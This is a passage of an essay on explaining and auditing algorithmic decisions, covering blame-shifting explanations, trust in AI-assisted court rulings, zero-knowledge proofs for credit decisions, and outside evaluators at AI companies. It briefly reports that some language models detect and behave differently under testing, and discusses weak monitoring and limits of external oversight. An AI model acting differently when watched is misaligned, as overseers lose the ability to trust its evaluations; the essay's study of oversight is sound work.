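Private companies have a stronger claim to secrecy when people can easily go elsewhere. A music service that won't explain its recommendations does little harm. But if most lenders in a country buy the same credit score, a person with a bad score may have nowhere to borrow, and her position becomes more like the prisoner's. European courts have rejected blanket claims of trade secrecy in such cases. This also seems morally right, because she can lose access to credit for years, while the company loses little by showing its method to a court in confidence.

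### Explanations that shift blame

An explanation can also make the wrong person look responsible. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways post-hoc explanations might do this.

First, explanations may lead people to blame the algorithm and draw attention away from the company that built it. Lima and colleagues draw on the philosopher T.M. Scanlon's view that we blame someone in response to the reasons behind what they did. A system that appears to give its reasons may therefore seem a suitable target for blame. In earlier experiments, people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges.

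Second, people may blame the decision subject. A counterfactual that shows her what to change suggests that she controlled the outcome. If she doesn't make the change, the next refusal looks like her fault. But she may not have this control. An applicant refused a loan for having too little collateral usually can't do anything about it. Lima and colleagues add that companies could exploit this impression of control. They also worry that a tool that seems to help people prove discrimination could leave that work to those who understand the system least.

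This is a conceptual argument supported by studies of related questions. None of the evidence cited directly tests whether a refused applicant gets more of the blame when she receives an explanation. The risk is still plausible, and it probably depends heavily on the wording. "You were refused because you missed a payment" treats the record as correct and presents the rule as if nobody had chosen it. "We take off three points for a missed payment, and our records show one in March. Tell us if this is wrong" gives her the same information and also makes clear who chose the rule and who could be mistaken.

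Lima and colleagues would have companies keep giving explanations and test them on the people who will receive them. They would also give priority to interpretable models and use binding regulation to keep developers responsible.

### Trust in unfavourable rulings

Explanations may also make people less likely to challenge a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, reports that on a seven-point scale, intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had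 reached its recommendation. On the same scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, and emotional confidence in the process averaged 2.72 and 3.60.

The study behind the press release is probably *Explanation matters*, which the legal scholar Brian Barry presented at a workshop in 2025, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Professor Brian Barry*.

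The midpoint of a seven-point scale is 4, so explanations moved people from distrusting the process to feeling roughly neutral about it, and on average they still leaned towards appealing. Participants also only imagined losing a case. When real money or freedom is at stake, the result may matter more to people than how well the court explains it. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice had affected the people whose cases went through them.

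The Dublin researchers present the increase in trust as a benefit for courts. Whether it is one depends on which people stop appealing. If 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, it matters how many of those 100 stop appealing. The reported results don't compare sound rulings with mistaken ones.

| | Appeals against wrong rulings | Appeals against right rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
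| No explanation | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| An explanation that only reassures people | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| An explanation that helps people find errors | 90 | 360 | 450 |

Both explanations reduce appeals, and the more useful one reduces them further. But the reassuring explanation leaves ten more people with wrong rulings they will not challenge. A court that measured only trust and total appeals could not tell which explanation it was giving.

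In the Dublin study, people's sense that the court respected them accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Respect is also valuable in itself. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) argue that people should be able to contest a court's use of AI both because this helps to correct errors and because it treats them with dignity. An explanation can still treat someone with dignity when the court rightly ruled against her. But if a court sends a polite explanation that gives someone no way to find a mistake, she may feel respected without being able to contest anything.

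Trust also ought to depend on how reliable the AI is. Oisin Suttle of Maynooth University and David Lillis of University College Dublin tested whether advocates could talk an AI judge into a verdict. Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* explains that they took real appeals on which the judges had disagreed and used language models as advocates. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports that they found advocates could sway the AI judge, "sometimes to a striking degree". So a person could receive a clear and courteous explanation of a recommendation that would have gone the other way if her opponent had used a weaker advocate.

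Barry now leads a five-year project on AI tools for courts. According to Trinity College Dublin's *About the Project*, the aim is for courts to adopt such tools only when judges, lawyers and the public trust them and believe that the process is just. This is a sensible requirement, but it would be unsafe as the only one, because the Dublin results suggest that a court could raise trust by explaining a tool better without making it more accurate. People have good reason to trust an unfavourable ruling if the explanation is true, the tool has done well in independent tests, and someone who could overturn the ruling will look at their objections.

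### Withholding information or limiting who gets it

Very little information is harmful no matter who receives it. The clearest example of such information is a misleading explanation, such as a feature attribution that fails a test of faithfulness. The lender shouldn't give it to the applicant as a reason for the refusal or to a regulator as evidence that the model is fair, though an auditor checking the explanation method still needs to see its failures. A letter that blames an applicant for something she could not control is another example. In both cases the lender still owes her an accurate explanation.

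Disclosing some information is harmful only for a time. If a lender plans to check a random sample of next month's applications for forged documents, neither the applicants nor most of the staff should know which applications will be checked. After the check, the lender can publish how it chose the sample and what it found.

Limiting the audience is enough to prevent most of the other harms. A tax office can tell an auditor which deduction triggers an inspection without telling taxpayers. A company can let a court examine its parameters under a duty of confidentiality while keeping them from competitors. A doctor can explain a difficult judgement to other doctors, who are better able to recognise a good reason that she can't fully put into words. Under these arrangements, an institution can still tell people which facts about them it used and defend its aims in public. The hospitalised borrower's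 loan officer could likewise explain her exception to an experienced colleague without having to turn it into a rule that every future applicant could exploit.

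## Can a decision be checked without publishing the model?

When a lender shows its model only to a court or an auditor, everyone else has to trust someone's account of what the model does. The two main ways to give them better evidence are using cryptography to prove particular facts about a decision without revealing the model, and letting outsiders inspect the model in confidence and publish their conclusions.

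### What source code leaves out

Kroll, Huey and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that even a system's source code may not show which rule decided a case. Publishing code does not prove that a lender used that code to make the decision. The result may also depend on settings, databases or the date, which are not in the code. If the program draws random numbers, running it again can give a different answer.

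Kroll and colleagues therefore start with a more basic property, which they call *procedural regularity*. An institution has this property if it fixed its rule before it saw the case, applied the same rule to everyone, and can show that the rule produced this result. It can prove all three without disclosing the rule.

The first tool is a *commitment*. The lender combines its rule with a long random number, runs both through a function that nobody can practically reverse, and publishes the resulting string. The string hides the rule, and the lender can't later find a different rule that fits it. Without the random number, someone could guess a short rule and check it against the string. If the scorecard's three weights were whole numbers between −10 and 10, and the pass mark were a whole number between 1 and 20, there would be only 185,220 possible scorecards, and a laptop could try them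 all in seconds.

The second tool is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a claim is true and tells her nothing else. With both tools, the refused loan would go like this:

1. In January the lender commits to its three weights and its pass mark, and publishes the commitments.
2. In March the applicant applies. The lender commits to the details it holds on her and gives her the means to open that commitment, so she can read them: an income of €20,000, one missed payment, three years at her address.
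3. The lender works out her score and refuses her.
4. It sends her a proof that the January rule, applied to those details, gives a refusal.
5. Her software, or a consumer group's, checks the proof against the published commitments.

For a rule this simple, most of the proof is addition. Some kinds of commitment allow anyone to add up the hidden numbers without seeing them. If C(w) is a commitment to the number w, the applicant can multiply each hidden weight by her own detail and add the results:

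2 × C(2) + 1 × C(−3) + 3 × C(1) = C(4)

The applicant sees only the scrambled strings, so she gets a commitment to her score without learning that it is 4. In the same way, she can compute a commitment to the pass mark minus her score minus one, which is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1. The lender refuses her exactly when this number is zero or more. To prove that it is, the lender commits to the number's binary digits, 0001, and proves that each is a 0 or a 1 and that together they make up the number in her commitment. The lender couldn't do this if the number were negative.

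A valid proof tells the applicant that the lender did not invent a stricter rule after seeing her name. If everybody's proof refers to the same January commitments, it also tells her that the same rule applied to everybody. (The lender has to publish the commitments where all applicants can see them. If it gave each applicant a different set, every proof would pass and every rule could be different.)

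With the proof, she can be sure that the rule used the facts she was sent, so the lender couldn't send her one list and score her on another. The proof doesn't show that the rule is fair. The Finnish lender could have proved that it took points off every man and every Finnish speaker in exactly the same way. The proof also doesn't show whether she really missed a payment, since it would be just as valid if that entry were false. She would find that error in step 2, and a plain list of facts without a proof would be enough for that.

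### Fair draws and tamper-proof records

Random selection is harder to check, because almost any result could have come from a fair draw. In 2011 the US State Department canceled the results of its annual visa lottery after a faulty program picked about 90% of the winners from people who had entered in the first two days. That error was large enough to notice, but an official who secretly reran a fair lottery until a friend won would leave no trace in the results. A friend with a 1% chance in each draw would have a 63% chance of winning at least once in 100 draws.

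Kroll and colleagues propose fixing the randomness in advance. The operator first commits to a secret number, and then someone it doesn't control rolls dice in public. The program combines the two numbers to determine every draw. The operator can't predict the dice when it commits, and entrants can't predict the draws because they don't know the secret number. A lender that approves some low-scoring applicants at random, to find out whether they would repay, could use the same procedure to show that no loan officer had picked a relative.

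Commitments also protect records. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes a protocol that combines them with zero-knowledge proofs to log automated decisions in a way that lets anyone check the logs' integrity. After a complaint, the lender could not change the applicant's March log entry without detection.

### Proofs about fairness and explanations

A shorter piece by the same team, also called *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), recommends deciding first what overseers need to know about a system and then designing it so that they can find out. It suggests thinking in terms of *invariants*, facts about the system that are true for every input. For the lender, one invariant might be that the program never reads an applicant's religion.

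Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that bias often comes from broader social processes rather than the code, so constraints set in advance cannot guarantee that a system is unbiased. She is right, because the lender could prove that its program never reads religion even if the program used postcodes as a proxy for it. This is a reason not to treat regularity as fairness, but the proof is still useful to an applicant who suspects that the lender made up a rule for her.

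Researchers have since tried to prove fairness more directly. *FairProof* (2024), by Chhavi Yadav and colleagues, lets a company certify that a decision is fair without revealing its neural network. Each certificate covers one customer and shows that changing a protected trait such as sex would not change the decision for her or for people with nearly the same details. Other protocols prove that approval rates in a committed dataset differ between groups by no more than a set amount.

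The result then depends on whether the dataset is complete. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women. If it leaves 250 of the refused women out of the dataset, the approval rate in the dataset is 60% for both sexes, and the lender can produce a valid proof of this. An auditor would have to check the dataset against a complete log of decisions to notice the missing women.

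*ExpProof* (Yadav et al., 2025) extends the approach to explanations by proving that a company computed a LIME explanation honestly from its committed model. For small neural networks, producing the proof took at most a minute and a half, and checking it about a tenth of a second. But an honestly computed LIME explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. The lender would do better to prove a counterfactual, which requires running the model again with the missed payment removed. The applicant would then know that her corrected score came from the committed model.

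Size has been the main obstacle. In 2024 zkLLM could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. In 2025 zkGPT took less than 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a 2019 model about a hundred times smaller. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. At present users cannot tell whether a routing service has secretly substituted a cheaper model or an attacker has tampered with the text. FlashProve works on "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of their parameters for each word, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times.

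If that overhead is all computing cost, an answer that costs a tenth of a cent would cost 7 to 10 cents with a proof. That is too much for a busy chat service, but trivial for a loan. The lender could avoid most of the cost by committing to the model and the applicant's file when it makes the decision, and producing a proof only if the applicant objects. If one applicant in a hundred objected, the proofs would cost less in total than the answers. The applicant would still learn only which model was used to refuse her, and somebody would have to examine the model to find out whether it is any good.

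### What an inspector can see

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors who see only a system's outputs cannot audit it rigorously. They distinguished this *black-box* access from *white-box* access, which includes the weights and internal activity, and from "outside-the-box" access to things like training data, code and documentation. The table applies their distinction to a lender that uses a language model.

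| Auditor sees | What she can do | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit paired applications and compare approval rates | Faults that appear only for inputs she did not try, and a model that behaves better when somebody is testing it |
| Weights as well | Suppress internal activity linked to religion and see whether decisions change | Why the lender chose this data and this pass mark |
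| Data and documents as well | Check how the lender defined a bad borrower and what its staff knew about faults | Whatever nobody wrote down |

Systems that behave differently when tested are a practical problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. A language model may do something similar even if nobody planned it, since some models can detect when they are being tested.

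Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testers have usually received the finished model shortly before its release. This can be too late, because some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. The lender has the same problem on a smaller scale, since testing its model before launch could not show whether loan officers would later learn never to overrule it.

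Inspection and cryptography are more useful together than apart. An auditor can examine the lender's model confidentially and confirm that it matches the published cryptographic commitment. Each applicant's proof then shows that her refusal came from the model the auditor saw, so the lender cannot show the auditor one model and use another to decide applications.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

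Developers of the most advanced AI systems began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies in 2026. They mostly examine claims about the safety of whole systems rather than decisions about individuals, but the arrangements are good evidence of how confidential inspection works when the company sets the terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company has started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its assessments. Anthropic cannot veto the assessments, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal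 AI Tools* (2026).

METR had already reviewed some of the company's claims on narrower terms. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They tended to agree with the claim, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

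A second comparison between public and private versions supports the same conclusion. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence may have been true, but "about two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

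OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears to fall well short of that promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he considers the evaluators credible and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

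One of the four, the research lab Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks, its staff may examine a handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access. Transluce has editorial control of its report but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, this clause keeps the public from learning what may be the most important results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's own agreement, which gives six people four months across training, evaluation and internal use.

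### Redaction

METR had much deeper access when it assessed how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, but its assessment lost much more to redaction. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

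METR negotiated a right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Transluce and Apollo have similar rights, and Transluce will list the requests OpenAI refused. These rights place little burden on a company and are very useful to readers, because a report with undisclosed cuts looks complete. Readers who know that the main evidence is missing can treat the conclusion as METR's opinion.

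An opinion may still be the best that outsiders can get. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is reasonable, since a rival could copy a training method as soon as it read about it. But the company itself decides which material that reason covers. When a lender claims a trade secret under European data protection law, a court or regulator sees the disputed material and rules on the claim. Nobody outside Anthropic had that power over these redactions.

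### Independence

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority over the company that Anthropic could not revoke. METR itself acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The rules for accountants would disqualify many people with such ties.

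METR's record partly answers the complaint about closeness. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. It also reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, which an evaluator beholden to the company would probably have left out.

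The complaint about authority is much harder to answer, and the dropped check is a good example. Anthropic called the check off, and METR could only report that. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It can question a company and judge its answers while the company gives it access, but the consequences that Bovens requires have to come from readers, customers or the state. An older METR post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful accountability.

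In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. When an audit is mandatory, a company can't threaten to shut auditors out altogether. But auditors may still have a reason to please the company if it can choose among them, because it may choose a lenient one. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditor.

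Somebody also has to be able to tell a good audit from a bad one. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says she thinks the best safeguard is for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. She argues that if they published only a verdict, hardly anyone could tell whether they had investigated well, and companies could more easily get away with hiring friendly evaluators. She also doubts that there is much to verify yet, since companies' safety claims are vague and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Six weeks later, METR published the assessment whose main evidence Anthropic had redacted.

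When the evidence must stay secret, a second evaluator could get the same access and repeat the work without seeing the first one's conclusions. If the two disagreed, the public would learn something even if every number were redacted. Transluce will instead give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than nobody seeing them, but the committee is part of the organisation being assessed.

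### Assurance and public justification

A confidential audit, even a thorough and independent one, would not meet Lazar's publicity requirement, because members of the community could determine only that somebody else is satisfied. Transluce similarly concedes that its own embedded assessments cannot replace public transparency and accountability.

A certificate that a credit model "passed an independent fairness audit" might mean that approval rates for men and women were within two percentage points of each other, or within twenty, so a lender could use it to overstate how fair the model is. Robodebt's ministers overstated the Ombudsman's report in much the same way. People can catch this kind of exaggeration only if they know what the auditor tested and what result would have counted as a failure.

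A lender needs to keep little secret beyond its model's parameters and its customers' records. It can show those only to an auditor and still publish its justification of the system and the tests the system had to pass. A refused applicant could then argue that the tests were too easy.

AI developers have a better case for secrecy, because a measurement of how fast their research is going may be valuable to competitors. But Anthropic had already told the public that the speed-up was less than twofold. Once a company makes a reassuring claim in public, it is hard to defend letting outsiders check the claim but not show anyone what they found. The company could at least publish beforehand which result would make it slow down, and let the evaluators announce whether they had found that result without giving the figure.
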